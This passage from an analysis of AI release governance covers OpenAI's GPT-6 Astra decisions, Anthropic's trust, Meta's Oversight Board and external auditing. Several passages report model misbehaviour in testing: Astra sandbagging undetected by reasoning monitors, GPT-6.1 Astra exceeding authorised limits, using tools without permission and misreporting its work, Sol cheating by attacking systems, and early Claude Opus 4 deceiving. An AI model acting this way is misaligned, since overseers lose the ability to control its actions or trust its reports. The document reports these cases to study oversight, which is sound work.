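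On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for a release. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

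Astra went on sale two days later in a restricted form. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), the public version would find and fix flaws in code but would not write even a demonstration attack, and the full version went first to a small group of testers.

Whoever approved Astra had no written standard for the safeguards of a Critical model. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework left those safeguards to a later update, which the company had not made when it rated Astra Critical. OpenAI therefore designed new safeguards, tested them and judged them sufficient itself. In the forensic experiment, experts were more biased where they had more discretion, so an appointment tie might matter most in a decision like this one. In its posts of 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI didn't say what the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee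 thought of the decision.

OpenAI also released Astra knowing that it was worse than Sol in one respect. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that the company monitors for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI said that it took the trend seriously and was still investigating it, but noted that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

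OpenAI's leadership neither chose nor paid one of Astra's reviewers, the US government. Officials examined the model before its release, under a scheme that can give them up to 30 days of access. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, Altman called the process productive and said that OpenAI had taken part voluntarily. The company could therefore presumably have released Astra without the review. The White House has not published the scheme's rules, and Altman's reported remarks don't include the officials' conclusions.

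### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had released less than four weeks earlier. The company had planned to release the new model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, according to the Otago Daily Times. The Wall Street Journal first reported the cancellation, and OpenAI confirmed it.

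Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in two respects, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It did not reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. In testing it used outside tools and services without asking permission, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. Jain also said that the model was less "lazy" than earlier ones, meaning that it gave up less easily on difficult tasks, but described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits, since a model that persists when it meets an obstacle is also more likely to overstep.

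This is the clearest public case of a developer dropping a planned launch for safety reasons. An employee announced the decision, and Jain's team works for the executives who wanted an October release. Jain was also fairly new to the job, since the previous head of safety systems had announced his departure in July. The company's decision not to release the model suggests that the departure of senior safety staff doesn't always lead to more lenient reviews.

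The cancellation also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. But GPT-6.1 was an easier case for the reviewers because its test results were worse than those of a model already on sale, whereas the GPT-4o testers had only their impressions. The two cases suggest that in-house reviewers are more likely to prevail when they have test results to support them, though OpenAI's promise may explain the different outcomes equally well.

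The staff may not have had to persuade anyone. Earlier that month, Altman had endorsed a call from Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development. The week before the cancellation, OpenAI had announced a temporary halt to training its top models on tasks that involve external tools, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The heads of the leading AI companies were due to meet President Trump the day after the cancellation, when they signed the accord on AI safety. Altman therefore had political reasons to be seen cancelling a risky model that week.

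The commercial cost may also have been modest. OpenAI had just released three GPT-6 models, and a spokesperson said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. But the company gave up a more capable product the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often announced new products.

Both explanations could be true. Safety staff may have recommended against the launch, and leadership may have agreed more readily than it would have a year earlier. Outsiders can't separate the two explanations without knowing what the staff advised and what Altman wanted before he heard their advice. The case therefore shows that OpenAI's internal process can end in a decision not to launch, but not that its reviewers can block a launch that leadership wants.

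The board committee's part in the decision is unknown. Christiano, its newest member, announced on 9 September that he was joining, so he arrived before the cancellation. In his quoted remarks, Jain credits internal testing and doesn't mention the directors. Staff may have stopped the launch before it reached the committee for a final review.

Jackson (2026) argues in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI was right to hold the model back, but that a private company should not have been the one to decide. He credits OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral" choice, but objects that it could just as freely have chosen to release the model. The public record offers no answer to this objection, since no outside body is known to have had the power to stop the launch.

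### Cases at other developers

In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside assessor it had chosen, had advised against releasing an early version of its model Claude Opus 4, even to Anthropic's own staff, because that version deceived people so often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic replied that the tests involved extreme situations and that it had since fixed a serious fault in that version. It then released a later version. Apollo was at most partly independent, because Anthropic had selected it, yet it gave unwelcome advice and Anthropic published it. Apollo's advice covered only the early version, so the public has to rely on Anthropic's own claim that the changes were enough.

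Anthropic has also restricted a release, giving one of its models only to selected organisations. In June 2026 it expanded access to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*. Before then, members of a group on the chat service Discord had reached the model by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access. A reviewer who approves a model on condition that few people can use it therefore relies on the company to keep everyone else out.

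Google, Meta and Microsoft have each withheld research systems because of possible misuse. Google announced its image generator Imagen in 2022 without releasing it. Meta did the same in 2023 with Voicebox, which imitates voices, as did Microsoft in 2024 with VASA-1, which animates a photograph of a face. None of these systems had a planned launch, so the companies gave up less by withholding them than they would have by cancelling a product. The announcements explained the risks but did not describe a separate reviewer refusing to approve a release.

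In the best-known example of a release without a required review, Microsoft launched a version of GPT-4 in India before the joint safety board had considered it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who testified about the launch, did not think the model was very dangerous, but wanted the company to follow its procedures reliably before the technology became more powerful, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, but called this a "speculative opinion". Outsiders would have trouble recognising a refusal to approve a release at xAI, because the company's framework has no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a release decision.

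### Why the cases give no approval rate

The table lists the main cases described above.

| Case | Who reviewed it | Who chose the reviewer | Reviewer's position | What leadership did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | In-house testers | OpenAI | Some had doubts | Released it, then withdrew it |
| Early Claude Opus 4, announced May 2025 | Apollo Research | Anthropic | Advised against release | Made changes and released a later version |
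| OpenAI's open-weight model, July–August 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Found it below the High threshold | Delayed it for more tests, then released it |
| Two unnamed OpenAI models, before May 2026 | Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's board | Formally requested delays | Did not push back, according to Kolter |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | OpenAI (body not named) and the US government | OpenAI; the government | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient; the government's view is not public | Delayed it, then released it with limits |
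| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's safety staff; the committee's role is unknown | OpenAI | Fell short of the company's standard | Cancelled the launch |

An approval rate calculated from this table would be meaningless. Three of the four named OpenAI models reached the public, which gives a rate of 75%. Counting only launches without a delay gives 25%, and the one model counted is the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days.

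The choice of cases is a bigger problem than the counting. Delays, cancellations and failures get more news coverage than the on-schedule approval of a sound model, even if a system card records the approval. Robinson alone worked on 12 frontier launches at OpenAI, most of which aren't in the table. Companies also decide what to disclose, and they would rather announce a cancellation that shows caution than admit that executives overruled their staff. The public learned of the committee's two requests only because of a lawsuit.

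The cases provide even less basis for comparing types of reviewer. The company or its board chose every reviewer in the table except the US government, whose conclusion about Astra is not public, so there is no group of independent decisions to compare with the others. No case includes two reviewers' verdicts on the same version of a model, which would at least have shown whether the more independent reviewer was stricter.

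The cases do rule out some extreme claims. Internal review at OpenAI does not always end in a release, since GPT-6.1 did not reach the public as planned. If Kolter's testimony is accurate, the board committee has done more than approve management's proposals. Employees and hired assessors sometimes criticise a model that the company wants to launch, as the GPT-4o testers and Apollo did. The GPT-4o update shows that reviewers' willingness to speak up is not always enough to prevent a bad release.

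None of this shows that appointment has no effect, because even a very lenient reviewer eventually refuses something. Over 12 launches, the lenient reviewer in the earlier worked example, who approved 88% of requests, would have a 78% chance of refusing at least one (1 − 0.88¹²). The strict reviewer, who approved 70%, would have a 99% chance. At least one refusal is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely with a strict reviewer as with a lenient one, so knowing that a company's reviewers have refused a model is very weak evidence about which kind they are.

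## Rules for appointing and removing reviewers inside a company

Outsiders can't tell from a handful of decisions how lenient an AI company's reviewers are, but they can sometimes read the rules the reviewers serve under. Those rules determine how much power leadership has over the reviewers. The table lists eight choices a company makes when it sets up a review panel and, for each, a rule that would limit leadership's influence.

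| Choice | Rule that limits leadership | Influence it blocks | Influence it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | An independent committee draws up the shortlist | Picking people who already agree | Views that most specialists share |
| Who confirms | Directors who aren't executives approve each name | Plainly unsuitable candidates | A shortlist of lenient people |
| Length of term | One long term, with no renewal | Fear of losing the next term | Growing attachment to colleagues |
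| Grounds for removal | Only misconduct or neglect, which someone outside management judges | Dismissal over a verdict | Pressure to resign, or closure of the whole panel |
| Pay | A fixed fee and no shares | Personal gain from a launch | Dependence on the fee |
| Staff and budget | Several years' money in advance | Starving the panel of help | Staff who hope for a job at the company |
| Reporting line | Straight to a board committee | Executives who soften a warning | A board that is close to the chief executive |
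| Right to publish | Written reasons, without trade secrets | Quiet overruling | Evidence the reviewers never saw |

### Shortlists, terms and dismissal

Nominating reviewers usually gives more power than confirming them. Suppose ten candidates are equally skilled but differ in strictness, from number 1, the strictest, to number 10, the most lenient. If leadership nominates numbers 8, 9 and 10, the strictest reviewer the board can confirm is number 8. If an independent committee nominates numbers 1, 2 and 3, the most lenient reviewer leadership can confirm is number 3. The confirming side can reject the whole list, but the seat then stays empty, which may suit leadership if the panel can approve releases with a vacant seat.

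Staggered terms lengthen the time a chief executive needs to appoint a majority of the panel. If five reviewers serve five-year terms and one seat opens each year, a chief executive who fills every vacancy gets a majority only in the third year. If all five serve one-year terms, the chief executive can replace the whole panel within a year. Resignations shorten both periods, so it also matters whether a replacement gets a full term or only finishes the old one.

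A rule that allows dismissal only for misconduct protects reviewers only if someone neutral decides what counts as misconduct. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's team on AI ethics, left the company in 2020 and 2021 after disputes over a critical research paper and the company's record on diversity. Gebru said Google had fired her, but Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules on confidential documents. OpenAI gave a similar reason for dismissing three safety researchers in 2026. Such a reason may be true, but colleagues can't be sure of it if the managers a reviewer has criticised also decide whether the reviewer broke the rules.

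A company can also close the whole panel without changing any reviewer's terms. In 2019 Google shut down an outside advisory council on AI about a week after announcing it, because staff objected to two of the members. A contract with the company gives the panel some protection, but if the company breaks it, a court may award only compensation. Reviewers can usually enforce their rights more easily if those rights are written into the company's charter or attached to a special class of shares.

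### Money, staff and a way to be heard

Small fees make it easier for reviewers to leave. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid the members of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or about $15,000 a year with the usual two meetings. In June 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the 11 members resigned. The resignations drew attention to the plan but also left Axon without most of its critics on the board. Higher pay attracts people who can give the work more time, but it also makes them more reluctant to lose their seats, so a company that pays well has more reason to rule out reappointment.

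Internal auditors are employees whose reporting line can protect them. In many large companies, they report to a committee of the board, which also has a say in the hiring, pay and dismissal of their head. At an AI developer, they could check whether a release file is complete and whether the safeguards work as the engineers described, and they could take complaints from staff. They would not have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Forensic experts showed less bias when they had less room for judgement, so reviewers' ties to whoever appointed them may distort these checks less than they distort a panel's verdict.

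The right to publish matters most for panels that can only advise. Leadership can easily ignore private advice, but has to explain itself if employees, customers and regulators can read it. Publication also lets outsiders judge a panel's reasoning. Reviewers would have to leave out details that could help an attacker, so the company would need a rule on who decides what to remove, because leadership could use that power to cut criticism too.

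### OpenAI's two overlapping boards

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the conditions. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. When directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

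These terms take the choice of committee members away from the company's executives. But nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors, including Sam Altman, also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who would have to remove a failing company director are that director's colleagues. If the nonprofit's board decides by simple majority, the two directors who serve only the nonprofit would need votes from four of the other nine to remove someone.

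OpenAI chose the overlap deliberately. Its *Our structure* says that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance" and help the mission and commercial success advance together. Directors who serve on both boards also know more about the company's plans, an advantage Adams and Ferreira see in a friendly board. But these directors have divided loyalties. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argued that if they put the company first, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss would mean nothing. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Zico Kolter's later testimony about two formal requests for delay is some evidence against Weissman's claim, at least on safety.

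Under the California terms, Kolter may observe the company's board and its committees, and he must receive any safety information its directors receive. OpenAI also had to find, within a year, a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. It did so about seven weeks early, on 9 September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board, though the announcement doesn't specify whether he gets the same documents and committee access as Kolter.

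Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version of the duty, which requires at least two directors, including the chair, who don't serve on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's version requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the chair. If "current" means a director in October 2025, Christiano joined too late to qualify, and one of the shared directors should have left the company's board. If it means a director at the deadline, Christiano qualifies. Moving an existing director off the company's board would have reduced the number of shared directors by one, whereas adding Christiano left it unchanged.

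Christiano is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any evaluation of models. Having this other position makes him less dependent on his seat at OpenAI than an employee would be. But if the committee's 2024 members all remain, three of its five members still sit on the company's board.

The California terms protect the committee's powers better than they protect its members. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no term lengths for members and no grounds for removing them. The nonprofit's board could therefore presumably replace Kolter with a more lenient chair without changing the committee's authority. Delaware also requires notice of significant changes in governance, which might cover such a replacement.

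The rule on resources has a similar weakness. If the nonprofit and the company disagree about what staff and support the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. This is unusually favorable to the overseer, but the committee would have to persuade that board, and most of its members also answer for the company's costs.

Shareholders also have some power over the company's directors. According to Not For Private Gain's statement, a two-thirds vote can remove directors, but shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. At the time of the restructuring, the nonprofit held 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. If votes follow shareholdings, removing a director without the nonprofit's support would take about 90% of the remaining shares (66.7 / 74), so it would need Microsoft's support. The other shareholders therefore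 seem unlikely to remove cautious directors against the nonprofit's wishes.

The nonprofit's own finances may be a bigger problem. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it will receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. The money would fund the nonprofit's grants rather than go to committee members, but a director who cares about curing diseases may still find it hard to vote for a delay that would shrink the budget for that work.

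### Two new directors and a definition of independence

In July 2026, David Vélez, chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, joined both of OpenAI's boards. Not For Private Gain alleges that both men's companies are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website, and that this may create conflicts of interest. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement praised their leadership and philanthropy and did not mention commercial ties.

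A customer's interests are hard to predict. A bank that builds its services on OpenAI's models may want new models quickly, but it would also suffer if an unsafe model leaked its clients' data. Neither man is known to sit on the safety committee. They would influence releases indirectly, by voting on who sits on it.

Their case also shows why it matters who decides whether a director is independent. Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning that they aren't managers or employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. The board itself decides whether a relationship could do so. Vince was to chair its audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Only independent directors may sit on that committee, so the board has presumably decided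 that he qualifies. Companies forming the board committees promised in the White House accord could also have to decide who counts as independent, and could avoid some doubt by leaving that decision to someone other than the board.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave people who own none of its shares the power to choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trust holds Class T shares, which pay nothing but let it elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors it could elect grew in stages, and Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos note in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) that its appointees held a majority on the board by July 2026.

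Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". The directors and the chief executive take part in this consultation, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 account by John Morley and other lawyers in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Their influence depends on whether trustees feel free to ignore an objection. Objecting to one or two candidates might change the trust considerably, as with authors who name reviewers they don't want.

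Trustees serve one-year terms, like the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but the other trustees, not leadership, decide whether to reappoint them. The short term therefore puts less pressure on them to please executives than to get along with each other. A trustee who wanted to confront the company over a release might hesitate if the other four wanted to avoid conflict.

The documents for Anthropic's 2026 share offering show that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The trust also doesn't decide on releases. To stop one that the chief executive wanted, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them with people who would. That may take too long to stop a single launch, but over several years it could change who runs the company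 and how cautious its leaders are.

Anthropic's seven founders hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder who stays has one vote on how to use the share, which lets them elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. The exemption, meant for companies with a dominant owner, has thus let a senior manager help nominate directors at a company whose structure was supposed to limit managers' power.

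The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive. The two members could deadlock, and if one left, the committee would have only one reviewer.

### Can shareholders overrule the trust?

Before the share offering, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and his colleagues had described this as a failsafe to protect stockholders. If the threshold were low, the trustees could use their power only as long as investors approved of how they used it.

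A follow-up post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, reached a different view after its author read the company's charter. The charter seemed to prevent Anthropic from taking away the trust's powers as long as the trust kept its Class T shares. This surprised the author, who was unsure how well the protections would work in practice. In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos still complained that the agreement behind the trust was secret and that shareholders had "little-understood powers" to override it.

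The share-offering documents show more clearly who could override the trustees. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reads them as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees vote on this through another special class of shares, and their votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. If Mowshowitz is right, the critics were correct that others can override the trustees, but the main threat comes from the people who build the models rather than from outside investors. Those people include the chief executive, who has one of the founders' seven votes.

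This arrangement protects the trust against investors who want faster launches, but much less in a dispute between the trustees and a popular chief executive. The employees may side with the trustees, since many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and those who have pledged the most to charity have the most votes. But they may trust the founders they work with every day more than trustees they rarely meet.

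Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a background in global health. Trustees without technical knowledge can choose directors who have it, but they would need advice on whom to choose. Anthropic's leaders are an obvious source of that advice.

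### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, launched in 2019, is the longest test of a reviewer that a technology company founded for itself. The board decides whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts on Facebook and Instagram, and its rulings on those posts bind the company.

Meta picked the first co-chairs of its Oversight Board, and together they chose the other founding members. Since then a committee of members has proposed new ones, and anyone may suggest a candidate. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice. Meta funds a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds the company that employs the board's staff and contracts with its members. Meta appointed the trustees, who formally appoint the members and can remove them for breaking the code of conduct but not for their decisions on posts.

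These rules weaken most of the direct ties. Meta can't dismiss a member over a ruling or immediately cut off funding. But the members it helped choose have influenced the choice of their successors, and when the money runs out, Meta decides whether to provide more. The board as a whole may worry about that decision even if no individual member fears losing a seat.

According to its annual report for 2021, the board overturned Meta's decision in 14 of 20 cases that year. This 70% rate is compatible with almost any error rate at Meta, and with a board that is strict, lenient or neither, because users had sent the board more than a million appeals and it chose which ones to hear. If Meta had been wrong in only 5% of a million cases, there would still have been 50,000 mistakes, and a board that looked for doubtful cases could easily have found 14. If it had drawn 20 cases at random, it would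 have expected to overturn one.

If an AI release panel chose which releases to examine, its refusal rate would be as hard to interpret as the Oversight Board's. A panel that considers every request wouldn't have this problem, though filtering requests before they reach the panel could still distort its figures.

Board members Yoshino and Lemos report that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and over 300 broader recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Partial adoption can mean very little, and the board may prefer to recommend things that Meta is likely to accept. Still, the board has continued to contradict Meta for years, even though Meta founded and funds it.

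Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on single posts, but Meta makes the final decision on its general policies. Restoring one post hardly affects Meta's profits, whereas delaying a frontier model could cost an AI company a large share of its revenue. An AI company might likewise accept binding rulings on small questions but treat a refusal to approve a launch as only advice.

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and published reasons. They have an interest in recommending a model like their own board, though they also describe that board as far from perfect. These rules would address reviewers' dependence on reappointment and make it visible when a company overrules them. The rules do less about selection, because a founder still has to choose the first members or the people who choose them.

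### Slow, uninformed or unaccountable

Insulated reviewers may delay useful products. At OpenAI's past pace of about 3.4 frontier launches a year, a review that added 30 days to each would add up to more than 100 days of delay a year. The company could reduce this by letting reviewers start while testing is still under way and by setting a deadline, but it must also decide what happens if they miss it. If the release goes ahead anyway, managers can avoid a full review by handing over documents late, but if it has to wait, reviewers can block a model without giving a reason. A fair rule might begin the deadline period only when the file is complete and require written reasons for any extension.

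A company can also make an independent panel lenient without choosing any of its members, by setting the majority it needs. A five-member panel that needs four votes to refuse a release will let through a model that three members consider unsafe. If it instead needs four votes to approve a release, two cautious members can stop a safe model.

Insulation can also leave reviewers poorly informed. The independent panel in the earlier example heard about only half of the flaws. Some panel members could observe project meetings, which would give them informal knowledge but might make them feel part of the team. A panel should also compare accounts from management and whistleblowers with those of internal auditors or outside assessors, because management may describe a problem too favourably and a whistleblower too harshly. Part-time members may not have time for this.

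The hardest objection to long terms and protection from dismissal is that they would keep the careless reviewer from the earlier example in place along with the strict and careful one. If members choose their own successors, they may also pick people like themselves, so the effects of a poor first choice could last for decades. A company could allow removal for poor performance if it measured performance by whether reviewers catch known flaws in planted cases, not by how often they say no. Reviewers would then lose their seats for repeatedly missing those flaws, but not for refusing launches with good reason. Someone other than leadership would have to write and score the test.

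Reviewers can also have too little support to use the power they hold. OpenAI's board had full authority to dismiss Altman, and did so in November 2023 with only a brief public explanation. Most of the staff threatened to leave, he returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. No rule on terms or removal would have helped the directors much, because the company couldn't function without the employees who wanted him back. A fuller explanation might have won some of those employees over.

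## External reviewers and who should choose them

An outside auditor still has an appointment tie to the developer if the developer selects the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit schemes in fields ranging from organic food to nursing homes. They concluded that a third-party audit may differ little from a company's audit of itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, controls the scope and access, and has little obligation to act on the results.

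Research on car inspections, which Raji and colleagues cite, shows that inspectors can favor the customers who choose them even without a bribe. Owners who could choose their inspector went to more lenient ones. They were also less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that had failed their car, so stations lost customers by being strict. In another study, stations that had more chances to sell customers other services were more likely to pass cars that broke the emissions rules.

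An AI auditor that also sells consulting would face the same temptation. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and later assesses them. The White House accord doesn't rule this out, because it has no rules on auditors' conflicts of interest. (Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she would probably gain from stricter rules on who qualifies.)

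*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI auditors also need a developer's cooperation to see its future models, and may avoid findings that could put that cooperation at risk. An auditor that takes no money from a developer can therefore still have a reason to please it.

AI auditors also have few potential clients. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the White House accord, all paying equal fees, would get 17% of its fees from each. It would need seven equal clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

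### Four arrangements

The table compares four ways of choosing an external reviewer. Real schemes vary, and some combine two of them.

| | Hiring by the developer | Choice from an accredited list | Assignment with pooled funding | Government review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer picks anyone it likes | The developer picks from a list that someone else keeps | An independent body assigns the auditor, ideally by lot | An agency uses its own staff |
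| Payment | The developer negotiates a fee | The developer negotiates a fee | A common fund pays a set fee | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers |
| Access | Whatever the contract allows | The contract, or a minimum in law | The same rules for every developer | Voluntary agreement, or a legal right |
| Reporting | To the developer, which usually controls publication | To the developer, and to the list-keeper if the rules require it | To the developer's board and the assigning body | To the agency and its political superiors |
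| Replacement | The developer can hire someone else | The developer can switch firms, and the list-keeper can strike one off | Only the assigning body can replace the auditor | The government can change the agency's leaders |

### Hiring by the developer

Developers choose most of their outside reviewers today, as OpenAI did when it signed agreements with four assessors in November. Stan reported that each company in the White House accord is to hire an auditor by 31 December. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Publication would make it harder for a company to hide a bad review, but "engage" seems to mean that the company would still choose the evaluator.

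*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed practical guide. It covers reviews of whether a company follows its own safety framework, which Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have committed to commissioning. These reviews don't assess whether the framework is good enough, so an honest reviewer can pass a company that follows weak rules. When OpenAI released Astra, OpenAI's framework set no standard for a Critical model's safeguards, so a compliance reviewer would have had nothing to compare Astra's safeguards with.

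Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm that could do the work. The two most promising are the Big Four accounting firms and specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. The accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and protect secrets, but know little about frontier AI. The evaluators understand the models but have no experience of compliance reviews. The researchers therefore suggest that a more ambitious company could hire one of each.

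It also sets out how much a company could do with the results:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | A Big Four firm and experts in particular risks |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company is organised | Internal reports and staff interviews as well | Technical systems and day-to-day practice as well |
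| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the report |
| After a failure | No delay | Delays to some actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delays to some actions until the company complies in all key areas |
| Frequency | When the company wants one | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A company that chose the minimalist options could truthfully announce that a large accounting firm had reviewed its compliance, even if the firm had found serious breaches.

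The main advantages of this arrangement are speed and control over secrets. A developer can sign a contract within weeks, vet each of the auditor's staff, show documents in a monitored room and log every file they open. These precautions matter because outside firms can cause security incidents. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite found 247 such incidents at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. The developer can also pick whoever knows most about a particular model, without waiting for someone else to assign an auditor.

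Auditors' need for a good reputation limits the damage to some extent. Companies often want a respected auditor because its approval convinces more people, and an auditor known for passing everything would lose that advantage. But Homewood and colleagues also warn that auditors want to keep large clients, and that small firms may feel this pressure most because one client can provide much of their income. Most specialist AI evaluators are small. METR, for example, has about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo about 15 to 20, according to Brundage and colleagues.

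### Access like an employee's

In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested embedding independent evaluators in AI companies. According to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*, there was a good chance that other developers would agree to this.

Permanent access would make evaluators less dependent on what managers choose to show them. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of factory inspections in which the accounting firm PwC missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews in advance.

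Employees may be more open with outsiders than the theory of friendly boards suggests. Homewood and colleagues note that staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. But others keep quiet because they fear retaliation or think a confidentiality agreement forbids them to talk. Private interviews and whistleblower protection would help reviewers more than unrestricted access to the building.

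The developer usually decides who gets access, however good that access is. If Anthropic can withdraw access from an evaluator who publishes a harsh report, an evaluator's place in the programme is not permanent, even if the programme is. Anthropic's policy includes conflict-of-interest rules for external reviewers. Such rules can exclude people who own shares or do other paid work for the company, but not those who agree with it or grow attached to its staff.

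### Grades of independence

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which they call AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, auditors examine more of the company, take less of what it says on trust, and must be more independent.

| Level | Typical length | Independence the auditor needs | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000–$600,000 |
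| 2 | Several months | Accreditation, several sources of income, public contract terms, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditor and developer | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Payment from someone other than the developer, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

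A level 1 auditor mostly accepts what the company says and can't detect deliberate concealment. A level 2 auditor should catch sloppy work and selective reporting of good test results, but still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving them. A level 3 auditor should catch most concealment. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think level 3 is very difficult today, and level 4 impossible.

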